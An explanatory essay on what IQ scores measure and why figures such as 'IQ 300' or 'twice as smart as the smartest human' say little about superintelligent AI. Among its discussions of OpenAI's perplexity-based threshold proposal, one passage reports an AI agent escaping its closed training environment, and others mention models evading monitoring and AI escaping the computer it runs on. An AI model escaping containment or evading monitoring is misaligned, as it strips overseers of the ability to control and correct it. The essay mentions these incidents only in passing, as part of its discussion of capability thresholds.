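# IQ as a measure of superhuman AI, and what "2x as smart as the smartest human" can mean

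## What an IQ score is

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tests with that of a reference population. Psychologists devised the first of these tests in the early twentieth century to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and soon used them on adults too. The average score is 100, and about two people in three score between 85 and 115.

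People who write about the future of artificial intelligence sometimes describe a system with an IQ of 300, or of several thousand, or one "twice as smart as the smartest human". These phrases sound like measurements, as "300 degrees" and "twice as heavy" do, but whether they are depends on how testers calculate IQ scores and what arithmetic those scores allow.

### Ratio IQ

The word "quotient" is left over from the first method, which used division. In Paris in 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon created a series of short tasks for children, and by 1908 they had sorted the tasks by the age at which an ordinary child could do them. A child who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental age" of eight.

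A mental age is hard to interpret without the child's actual age, since a mental age of eight is advanced for a six-year-old but delayed for an eleven-year-old. Subtracting one age from the other is not much better, because a year's lag means far more at three than at ten. The German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed dividing mental age by actual age. *The importance of low IQ to early diagnosis of autism* explains that this ratio is somewhat independent of the child's age. A one-year lag gives a ratio of 2/3, or 0.67, at age three and 9/10, or 0.90, at age ten. American psychologists multiplied the ratio by 100, and this became standard practice.

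Lewis Terman of Stanford University popularized this ratio IQ with his 1916 revision of Binet's scale. His team tested about 1,000 ordinary schoolchildren, each within two months of a birthday. Over three rounds of revision, they moved tasks between age levels until the median child of every age had a mental age equal to his or her actual age. Terman therefore built the average of 100 into the scale rather than discovering it in children.

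A six-year-old who passes every task up to and including the level for age twelve, and none beyond it, has a mental age of 12 and so a ratio IQ of 12/6 × 100 = 200. The tasks at the age-twelve level included repeating five digits backwards and explaining words such as "pity" and "envy".

A six-year-old who does as well on these tasks as the average twelve-year-old has an IQ of 200, because the child's mental age is twice their actual age. The score doesn't show whether a twelve-year-old has twice the intelligence of a six-year-old. Stern, who invented the quotient, did not think the scale could settle even simpler comparisons. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925), he called it meaningless to state that children's achievements differ more, or less, between ten and eleven than between six and seven. Treating each year as an equal step was "merely a methodical device" for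 seeing whether a particular child was keeping pace with other children, which was all Stern wanted from it.

The method fails for adults. Scores on the tests of the time rose through childhood and levelled off at around sixteen, so the average forty-year-old did no better than the average sixteen-year-old. Dividing mental age by actual age therefore gives an average forty-year-old an IQ of 16/40 × 100 = 40. In *The Mental Age Concept*, L. L. Thurstone (1926) argued that if both age groups have the same average score, a mental age of 40 is the same as a mental age of 16. And since no age group averages higher, an adult who scores above that average has no corresponding mental age.

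Terman dealt with this by counting everyone over sixteen as sixteen and adding two levels of harder tasks, with credits in months chosen so that ordinary adults would get about the right score. The credits for the whole scale added up to 19.5 years, so the highest IQ any adult could get was 19.5/16 × 100, or 122. A six-year-old with the same perfect performance would have scored 325.

Thurstone also recalled that the US Army's tests of recruits in the First World War led some commentators to conclude that the average American adult had a mental age of 12 or 13. The average adult can't be well below average, so something was wrong with the age standard. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied that the Army's results were as valid a basis for that standard as the few hundred tests of schoolchildren the commentators relied on.

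Thurstone wanted to replace mental ages and quotients with a person's standing among people of the same age, expressed either as a percentile (the percentage who score lower) or as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

### Deviation IQ

Modern tests do more or less what Thurstone asked for, though they kept the old name. In 1939 David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published *The measurement of adult intelligence* together with a scale built specifically for adults. Most of the tests that clinicians had been using on adults until then had no standards for anyone over 18. The score that came out of this approach is a deviation IQ, and from here on "IQ" without a qualifier means this one:

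IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the person's distance from the mean of a norm group, in standard deviations. The norm group is the sample of people whose results determine which IQ each test score corresponds to. Someone at the mean has z = 0 and an IQ of 100, and someone two standard deviations above it has an IQ of 130.

In an invented example, a publisher gives a 60-question test to a norm group of 2,000 adults in their late twenties. A 27-year-old woman then takes the test and answers 47 questions correctly, which is her raw score. Of the 2,000 people in the norm group, 1,900 scored lower, which puts her at the 95th percentile. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, 95% of people score below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Her IQ is therefore 100 + 15 × 1.645 = 124.7, which the publisher rounds to 125.

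Her 47 correct answers affect her IQ only through her rank. If the publisher had chosen harder questions, she might have answered only 30 correctly, but her IQ would still be 125 if everyone else's score had also fallen and the order had stayed the same. The publisher also creates the bell shape by converting raw scores to ranks and fitting the ranks to the curve, however the raw scores were distributed.

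An IQ can also be calculated without ranks, from the mean and standard deviation of the norm group's raw scores. If the mean is 35 and the standard deviation is 8, a raw score of 47 gives z = (47 − 35)/8 = 1.5, which is an IQ of 122.5. The two methods agree exactly only when the raw scores are normally distributed. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* recommends calculating from means and standard deviations for people with intellectual disabilities, because so many of them receive the lowest score in the publisher's ordinary tables, where differences between people no longer show.

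The formula that converts ranks into points also works in reverse. If IQs follow the normal curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130 and about one in 740 above 145. The standard deviation of 15 is a convention, and some tests use a different one. Wechsler's tests use 15, but *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a 2025 review of studies of a metabolic disorder, combined them with results from the Stanford–Binet and Culture Fair tests on a standard deviation of 16. The same person, three standard deviations above the mean, has an IQ of 145 on one scale and 148 on the other.

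The choice of norm group matters much more. Testers conventionally compare people with others of about their own age, so a 22-year-old is compared with people aged 20 to 24 and an 88-year-old with people aged 85 to 89. In *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Kaufman (2021) argues that this makes sense for children but very little sense for older adults, who compete with adults of every age. Age norms also hide any decline in reasoning, because the comparison group declines too. A person can keep an IQ of 100 for decades while solving fewer and fewer problems. Kaufman would score everyone against a sample of all adults.

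Norm groups also go out of date. Through most of the twentieth century each generation answered more test questions correctly than the one before, a trend called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) describes the usual rule, which is that old norms inflate scores by 0.3 points for each year since the publisher collected them, and that a psychologist diagnosing intellectual disability should subtract the excess. On that rule the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, with norms from 2007–2008, had come to give scores about 5 points too high. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, so a few IQ points, and the age of the norms behind them, can now determine whether a defendant may be executed.

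### The g factor, and what IQ predicts

An IQ test adds together scores on very different tasks, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and memory for strings of digits. Adding them makes sense because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern across school subjects in 1904, and psychologists have since found it with almost every mental test they have tried. Across a large group the correlations are nearly always positive, but they are far from perfect, and plenty of people are good with words and bad with shapes.

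Spearman proposed summarising the pattern with a single statistical factor, g. In the simplest version, each test score is a weighted portion of g plus a remainder specific to that test. The weight, or loading, is the correlation between the test and g. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a pattern test a loading of 0.7, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the two. In practice, statisticians start from the observed correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them. A long IQ test with varied parts gives a good estimate of where a person stands on g.

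Spearman's g summarises correlations between tests, which exist only across a population of people who differ. The correlations don't show that g is a substance that clever people have more of. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations and so no g, yet people would reason just as well as they do now. Psychologists still disagree about what produces the correlations. Some suspect one common cause in the brain, others many separate processes that different tests draw on in overlapping sets, and others that abilities help one another to grow during childhood. All three would produce much the same correlations.

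IQ predicts both school grades and job performance. *Intelligence and school grades* (Roth et al., 2015) pooled 240 samples and found a correlation of 0.54 with grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. For job performance, the standard estimate used to be 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected and lowered the estimate to 0.31, though some personnel psychologists dispute this revision. With a correlation of 0.31, people one standard deviation above average in ability are on average about a third of a standard deviation above average at their jobs. That is useful to an employer hiring hundreds of people, but it predicts any one person's performance poorly. These correlations all come from people within the ordinary human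 range.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

What one may do with the number is a separate question. The standard vocabulary for it comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens defined measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how much one can alter the numbers without losing any information.

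On an **ordinal scale**, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Race placings are an example. The runner in first place beat the runner in second, but you can't tell from the placings whether the gap was a second or a minute. Replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 400 would lose no information.

On an **interval scale**, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Ratios are not meaningful, because the zero is a convention. The number doubles from 10°C to 20°C only because of where the Celsius scale puts its zero. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and measured from absolute zero, the warmer one is about 3.5% higher.

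A **ratio scale** has a true zero, and it is the only kind of scale on which "twice as much" makes sense. A 10-kilogram sack weighs twice as much as a 5-kilogram sack, whether the weights are given in kilograms or pounds.

Stevens put intelligence scales among the ordinal ones, adding that they "try to approximate interval scales" and that nobody needs to define what zero intelligence would be. This fits the way publishers construct IQs. The formula makes the gap between 100 and 115 equal to the gap between 130 and 145 in standard deviations, but nothing in the procedure shows that the two gaps are equal amounts of ability. The procedure also doesn't supply a zero, which is a problem for anyone who wants to double an IQ. Psychologists routinely calculate averages and standard deviations from ordinal scores. Strictly speaking, this is illegitimate, but Stevens conceded that it often leads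 to fruitful results and advised care with the conclusions.

### Item response theory

The most serious attempt to make a test do more than rank people starts from the individual question, which test-makers call an item. The obvious measure of an item's difficulty, as *Binet's Error* describes, is the proportion of people who get it right, but this proportion depends on who takes the test. An item that 80% of engineering students get right may be too hard for most of the general public.

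Item response theory is a family of models that tries to pull the two apart, giving each person an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance P of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose a person's ability is 2 and an item's difficulty is 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P = 1/1.37, or 73%. When ability and difficulty are equal the chance is 50%. At three units above the item's difficulty it is 95%, and at three units below, 5%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

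The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the chances the same. The zero is therefore as arbitrary as it is in Celsius. Some psychometricians hold that the units are at least equal, which would make this an interval scale. Others reply that one could stretch the ability scale unevenly, change the formula to compensate, and fit the same answers equally well. They seem to be right that the equal units come from the choice of formula, although the formula is a natural one and testers have found it very useful.

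An ability estimate is the value that best fits a person's answers. Suppose someone attempts four items with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and gets three right. At an ability of about 1.9, the model puts their chances of answering each item correctly at 95, 87, 71 and 48%. These add up to about three expected correct answers, so the estimate is about 1.9. The estimate would be the same whichever three they got right, even if they failed the easiest item and passed the hardest, though a tester would have reason to investigate that pattern.

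If he gets all four right, his ability can't be estimated, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score better. An ability of 5 fits better than 4, and 50 fits better than 5. To estimate his ability, the test needs an item hard enough that he fails it.

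## IQ-style numbers in writing about superintelligent AI

Writers on AI use "superintelligence" for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Those who give such a system an IQ have usually picked the number rather than calculated it. This is harmless if the number only illustrates that the gap is large, since a number ten times bigger would work just as well. An author who offers the number as a measurement should be able to name the test and the norm group. Using an IQ number is risky when a conclusion about how fast AI will overtake people, or how much warning they will get, depends on the number or the scale behind it.

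### Figures in the thousands

Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why introduced many lay readers to superintelligence in 2015. Urban imagined an AI that reaches the understanding of a four-year-old and, a few hours later, is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. He wrote that people call an IQ of 130 smart and one of 85 stupid, but have no word for an IQ of 12,952. He didn't explain how he got either figure, and if intelligence were proportional to IQ, an AI 170,000 times as intelligent as an average person would have an IQ of 17 million. Urban plainly chose the numbers for their size, to stop readers from picturing a superintelligence as a very clever professor.

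In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of a machine with an IQ of 6,455 to argue against such figures. A person's IQ is informative, he pointed out, because researchers know what it tends to correlate with. Nobody has any such data for a machine with an IQ of 6,455. It might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else", and it could then have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult.

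Bostrom therefore dropped IQ and asked which tasks an AI might do far better than people: improving AI systems, planning, persuading, hacking, inventing technology, and earning money. An AI that was superhuman at only the first of these could use that skill to acquire the rest, whatever it scored on pattern puzzles. He raised the bundle of test-solving algorithms only as a possibility, and it doesn't describe today's leading models, which do much more than solve puzzles. But we still lack the data to tell what an AI's IQ score implies about its other abilities.

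Figures like Urban's have some value because almost everyone knows that an IQ of 100 is average and 150 is exceptional, and can quickly infer that a score in the thousands means "far beyond anyone alive." The formal definition of superintelligence doesn't engage most people. The silly precision of 12,952 even helps, since readers can tell from it that nobody measured the number. A reader who concludes that the AI would be much further above Einstein than Einstein is above them has understood Urban correctly.

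Readers may also think that an IQ test for superintelligence exists, or that a superintelligence would have more of whatever clever people have. Bostrom warned that humanlike pictures of this kind give people unfounded expectations about an AI's psychology and abilities. In an article for newcomers, an IQ-style number still seems worth the risk of misleading them, but it isn't once someone uses the number in calculations.

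### Yudkowsky's line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made Urban's point earlier and without numbers. In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay now on the site Read the Sequences, he describes a diagram from his lectures. It shows a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse, then a chimp, then the village idiot and Einstein side by side. All four are near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Most people instead picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky puts the two men together because they have the same brain parts and differ by, at most, some minor genetic tweaks. The difference in brain design between either of them and a chimp is far larger, and he adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

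If the line is right, there is a lot of room above Einstein, which is the essay's main argument. An AI that had reached the village idiot's level would also be almost at Einstein's, so people would have little time between an AI that seems dim and one that outthinks everybody. Yudkowsky drew the diagram when lecturing on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems that improve themselves could quickly surpass people. In that context, the spacing of the points is a premise, even though the line has no numbers.

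Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap: he had read about planet-sized computers when he was twelve, and he thought those belonged on the right. He conceded in the same essay that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. The cultural explanation also doesn't answer Hofstadter's objection, because Hofstadter could accept that planet-sized minds are possible and still think that Einstein belonged far from the village idiot.

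When the essay first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter agreed with the order of the points but asked what the scale was. Einstein might be 20% smarter than the commenter, three times as smart, or ten times as smart, and each answer would be correct on some scale. In Stevens's terms, Yudkowsky was drawing conclusions from the distances between points on an ordinal scale.

Another commenter, Anna Salamon, proposed that the distances could stand for either the design effort needed to build a mind or how much the mind can accomplish. Measured by design effort, the gap between chimp and human is clearly far larger than the gap between two humans, because evolution took so much longer to produce it. It is less clear whether the same is true when measuring what a mind can accomplish.

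The spacing also depends on the axis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimp can solve 10 kinds of problem, the village idiot 1,000 and Einstein 100,000. On an ordinary axis, the idiot is 990 units from the chimp and Einstein is 99,000 units from the idiot, a hundred times as far, which is Hofstadter's picture. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the number by ten, the two gaps are the same size, so Einstein isn't next to the idiot on either axis.

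Yudkowsky accepted Salamon's distinction but doubted that the two axes would diverge as much as the commenters thought. He replied that anyone can rig a scale of accomplishment, for example by counting how many times a mind has invented general relativity. Accomplishment also depends on luck. If one of two identical Einsteins spends his life in an asylum while the other is free to do physics, only the second will look like a genius. Yudkowsky wanted to measure whatever in the mind produces the accomplishments.

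These are good reasons to distrust a list of achievements, but they don't show that people are close together in ability. The design-effort axis is relevant to how soon AI developers will get from a dim system to a brilliant one, and the accomplishment axis to what happens when they do. One commenter who sided with Hofstadter held that minor tweaks to the brain had brought enormous gains in performance. That is more worrying for AI than Yudkowsky's diagram, since it means that a little more design work could greatly increase ability.

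In 2017, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, compared the line with the history of AI. Chess programs were beating amateurs by the late 1960s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, whereas machines should cross the human range quickly if it is only a sliver of the line. One explanation he considered was that the human range is wide.

AI took about three decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, but only about three years in mathematics. Mukunda (2026) points out in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem just three years after saying that its models were good at grade-school math. Years are a poor measure of the range's width, because AI companies now spend vastly more than chess programmers did. Still, the width seems to depend on the subject, and if it does,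 no single scale has the right spacing for every subject.

Alexander has also used numbers to show how steady progress can feel sudden. In an account of a later dispute about the speed of AI progress, he imagined an AI's score going from 66 to 200 in one year. In his scenario, everything in society changes that year, and somebody later finds the right metric, on which the AI had been improving at the same rate all along.

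### A standard deviation a year

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI was moving up by roughly one standard deviation of IQ every year, but added that this was a vibe and not scientifically accurate. At that rate, an AI that started at the human average would reach 175 after five years, which is too high for a norm group of a few thousand people to calibrate.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, replied that describing AI progress with a human yardstick is like comparing apples with oranges. The psychologist Warne, chief scientist at a company that runs an IQ-testing site, takes a similar view in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the tests measure human reasoning, while systems such as ChatGPT predict patterns in language without understanding concepts. The claim that they lack understanding is contentious,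 but the objection doesn't depend on it. Even if an AI understands everything it reads, someone still has to show that its answers mean what the same answers would mean from a person.

Altman's caveat makes it unfair to hold him to the figure, but he stated the same idea more carefully in his essay *Three Observations*. He wrote there that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential. Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that "linearly increasing intelligence" only means something if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has shown they are.

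Altman's formula has equal steps, because each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by one. But it has no fixed zero, so the meaning of "twice as intelligent" depends on the unit used to count resources. Suppose a model was trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If we count single operations, its intelligence is 25, and a model twice as intelligent would need 10⁵⁰. If we count in units of 10¹⁵ operations, its intelligence is 10, and doubling that to 20 would take 10²⁰ units, or 10³⁵ operations. The two answers differ by a factor of a million billion.

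Altman's two claims together imply a relationship between resources and value that doesn't involve intelligence. If value grows faster than exponentially in the logarithm of resources, it grows faster than any fixed power of resources, such as their square or cube. This is a very strong claim about economics, and one could check it against spending and revenue without giving any model an IQ.

Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, expects the opposite. He thinks the AI companies assume that enough intelligence brings the power to do anything, and offers Los Alamos as a counterexample. The laboratory had many of the best physicists alive but accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went on plants that made uranium and plutonium. But a share of the budget is a weak guide to importance, and Mukunda himself quotes Oppenheimer's testimony that there would have been no bomb without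 the scientists.

Mukunda's argument from feedback is better. In mathematics and coding, a wrong answer shows up quickly, so extra intelligence helps right away. A cancer experiment on living patients takes years to give a result, however clever the person or machine that designed it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already complained that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, excerpts Davis's review. Neither Davis nor Mukunda shows that the gain in power would be small. But if Mukunda is right about feedback, it will vary a lot from task to task, and nobody could work out its size from even a perfect intelligence score.

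Brock also criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extends straight lines to human-level AI by 2027. This scale resembles Binet's mental age, and Thurstone's objection still applies, because the scale has no levels above the ordinary adult. Even so, the essay has predicted the direction and rough speed of progress well, as the Navier–Stokes result suggests. A scale can be psychometrically unsound and still support successful extrapolation, at least for a few years.

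### Planning around an "AI IQ"

In 2023, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued that many people who work on AI plan as if AI systems had an IQ, though hardly any of them would say so if asked. He called this an alief, a philosopher's term for a gut feeling that conflicts with a person's actual beliefs. His evidence included graphs of future AI progress with an axis that nobody could put units on, experts' talk of "cat-level" and "dog-level" AI, and the general levels some laboratories use to sort systems.

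According to Alfour, the alief supports a comforting story. In this story, AI climbs the scale and, before it reaches the truly dangerous level, causes a survivable accident that frightens governments into acting. The story implies that carrying on is fine for now, and perhaps better than pausing, because a pause would delay the accident that makes everyone cooperate.

Alfour thinks this fails because the scale doesn't exist and there is no agreed test for it. He says an AI's results on a few tasks don't predict its results on the rest the way a person's do, a claim that others have since tested statistically. AI abilities have also arrived in an order people didn't expect. People once considered chess and logic the highest forms of thought, but machines mastered both long before they could hold a conversation. The language models of 2023 wrote fluent essays but couldn't count the letter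 "i" in "inconspicuous". Without knowing which abilities come with a given level, nobody can say that a survivable accident would come before a fatal one. People also get used to events that would have sounded like science fiction five years earlier, such as the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over AI.

The claim about order is the easiest to check, because OpenAI wrote down an order in advance. By July 2024, the company had shown its staff five levels (Fortune, 2024): conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that does the work of a whole organization. Problem-solving models, agents and new mathematics have since appeared in roughly that order. This is weak evidence against Alfour's claim, because OpenAI was also choosing what to build next. The levels are also too coarse to show when an AI could, for example,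 escape from the computer it runs on.

The planning that Alfour described has been explicit since November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

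Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability p to each piece that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

The average inside the brackets is the model's loss. Lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options each time.

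OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for perplexity a week before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a huge body of text. Perplexity tracks that process directly and also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

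An IQ score compares a person with other people, but the calculation of a perplexity-based "IQ" involves no people, so someone would have to add that comparison by other means. Comparing models from different companies is also awkward, because they cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of one in 2^1000. One cuts it into 500 pieces and has a perplexity of 2^2 = 4. The other cuts it into 400 longer pieces and has a perplexity of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, although it predicted the passage equally well.

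A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of the progress in AI, including gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's good answers after it has learned to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The models improved enormously in that time, but anyone watching perplexity for a warning would have seen almost no change.

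Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made the same complaint using figures from a capabilities index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss (error in predicting text) but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These scores look like IQs but aren't calibrated against a group of people. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on text prediction would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions.

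All this supports Alfour's main point. Even Pachocki's graph, the best attempt so far at an official "AI IQ", didn't let anybody forecast particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which height on the graph.

Alfour's argument still allows for thresholds on particular abilities, which a developer can set without believing in any overall scale. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but wants developers to also track measures such as how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The drawback of this approach is that someone has to guess in advance which abilities will be dangerous.

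Warnings have been of some use. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained, and Constantin reports that the company described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. The comforting story came partly true, since something went wrong, it was survivable, and a developer stopped for a while. OpenAI paused because of one specific thing an AI did, not because a score had crossed a threshold.

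Altman and Brockman seem to half accept this. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and the answer could be the same for models with very different perplexities. They didn't propose where the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a comment published under the same title, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called their statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

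## What the IQ scale can say about a mind above every human

Limiting how far AI may get ahead of people requires a scale that continues past the smartest person. The IQ formula allows scores such as 300 or 6,455, but a score is informative only if it corresponds to some fact about the test-taker, and scores above the best human's soon stop corresponding to any.

### Doubling a score

A person with an IQ of 200 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100, and a change of units is enough to prove it. Psychologists report many test results as T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

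T = 50 + 10z

A person with an IQ of 200 is (200 − 100)/15 = 6.67 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a T-score of 50 + 10 × 6.67, or about 117. The average person has an IQ of 100 and a T-score of 50. The ratio between the two people's scores is therefore 2 in IQ points but 2.33 in T-scores. On a ratio scale, changing the units would leave the ratio the same.

The IQ scale is as arbitrary as the T-score scale. Its mean of 100 is left over from ratio IQ. If publishers had chosen a mean of 1,000 and kept the same standard deviation, a person with an IQ of 200 would score 1,100, only 10% above average.

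"Twice as smart as the average person" means an IQ of 200 if we double the IQ, but 175 if we double the T-score. If the smartest human has an IQ of 195, doubling the IQ gives 390, and doubling the T-score gives a score equivalent to an IQ of 365.

Percentages fail for the same reason. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) warns that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. On the T-score scale, the same two people score 70 and 50, so the difference would be 40%. He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136, so "30 points smarter" is also a doubtful claim.

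### Reading IQ as rarity

An IQ does tell us a person's rank, so one could define a very high IQ by how few people would reach it. Far above the mean, the normal curve gives approximately

fraction of people above z = exp(−z²/2) / (2.507 × z)

where 2.507 is the square root of 2π. For an IQ of 195, z is 6.33 and z²/2 is about 20.06. The top of the fraction is then about 1.95 in a billion, and dividing by 2.507 × 6.33 = 15.9 leaves about 1 in 8 billion. With some 8 billion people alive, we should expect about one of them to score above 195.

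For an IQ of 300, z is 200/15 = 13.33 and z²/2 is 88.9. Since exp(−88.9) is about 10^−38.6, dividing by 33.4 gives roughly 1 person in 10^40. To expect one such person, you would have to test everybody on more than 10^30 Earths. For 6,455, the figure Bostrom made fun of, z is 423.7 and z²/2 is about 89,747, giving 1 person in 10^38,980, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | One person in |
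|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 10^40 |
| 6,455 | 424 | 10^39,000 |

The lower rows extrapolate the curve beyond the people tested. A norm group of 2,000 has one person at the 1-in-2,000 level, an IQ of 149. Every higher score, including the 195, assumes that the curve keeps its shape where the publisher has nobody to check it against.

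An AI that beats all 8 billion people ranks first, whether it is slightly better than the best person or does a century's worth of physics in an afternoon. Based on rank alone, its IQ is a little over 195 in either case.

Standard deviations can extend past the top of a population when the quantity being measured has its own units. If men average 175 centimetres in height with a standard deviation of 7, a five-metre giraffe is 46 standard deviations above the mean, which is meaningful because we can measure the giraffe in centimetres. An IQ test has no comparable unit, because it only counts correct answers and the publisher decides how many questions to ask.

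The invented test from earlier has 60 questions, a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 8. An AI that answers every question correctly is 25/8 = 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 147. Suppose the publisher adds 82 questions that nobody in the norm group can answer. The human mean and standard deviation stay the same, but if the AI gets all 142 right, its IQ is about 300. With about 3,400 questions, its IQ would be 6,455, even though the AI itself hasn't changed.

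### A "math IQ" of 177

A 2026 blog post works in the opposite direction, from rarity to IQ. It estimates how rare a person who could match an AI would be, then uses the bell curve to convert that rarity to an IQ. Mathematics suits this method because its competitions publish their results. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and about 7,000 a year qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That is about 1 in 600, or an IQ of 144. According to the post, OpenAI's o1 reached this level in 2024. Six Americans a year make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is about 1 in 680,000, or an IQ of 170. An American gets full marks at the IMO about once every two years, which is about 1 in 8 million, or 5.16 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 177.

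In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42. The post concludes that AI has a "math IQ" of at least 177.

The AI scores themselves look sound. According to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to answer within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help.

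The rarity figure is more doubtful, because it treats all 4.1 million Americans of a given age as if they had tried. A gifted teenager who never competed counts as someone who couldn't have done it. The IMO's rules restrict the contest to people under 20 who have been in full-time school, and each country selects a team of at most six. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes the American route as two rounds of exams, a national olympiad for the top 500, then training camps. In poorer countries, many gifted teenagers never get the chance to compete. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) reports that high-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but 64% of IMO gold medallists.

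This changes the IQ fairly little, because the curve falls so steeply. If ten times as many Americans could have got full marks with the right training, the IQ would drop from 177 to 171, and if a hundred times as many could have, it would drop to 163.

A bigger problem is that the IMO tests one skill. The post calls its figure a *math* IQ, but the same method gives a pocket calculator an "arithmetic IQ" above 195, since nobody can multiply twelve-digit numbers as fast. An ordinary IQ test samples many skills, and its score can also indicate ability in skills it doesn't test, because the two are correlated in people.

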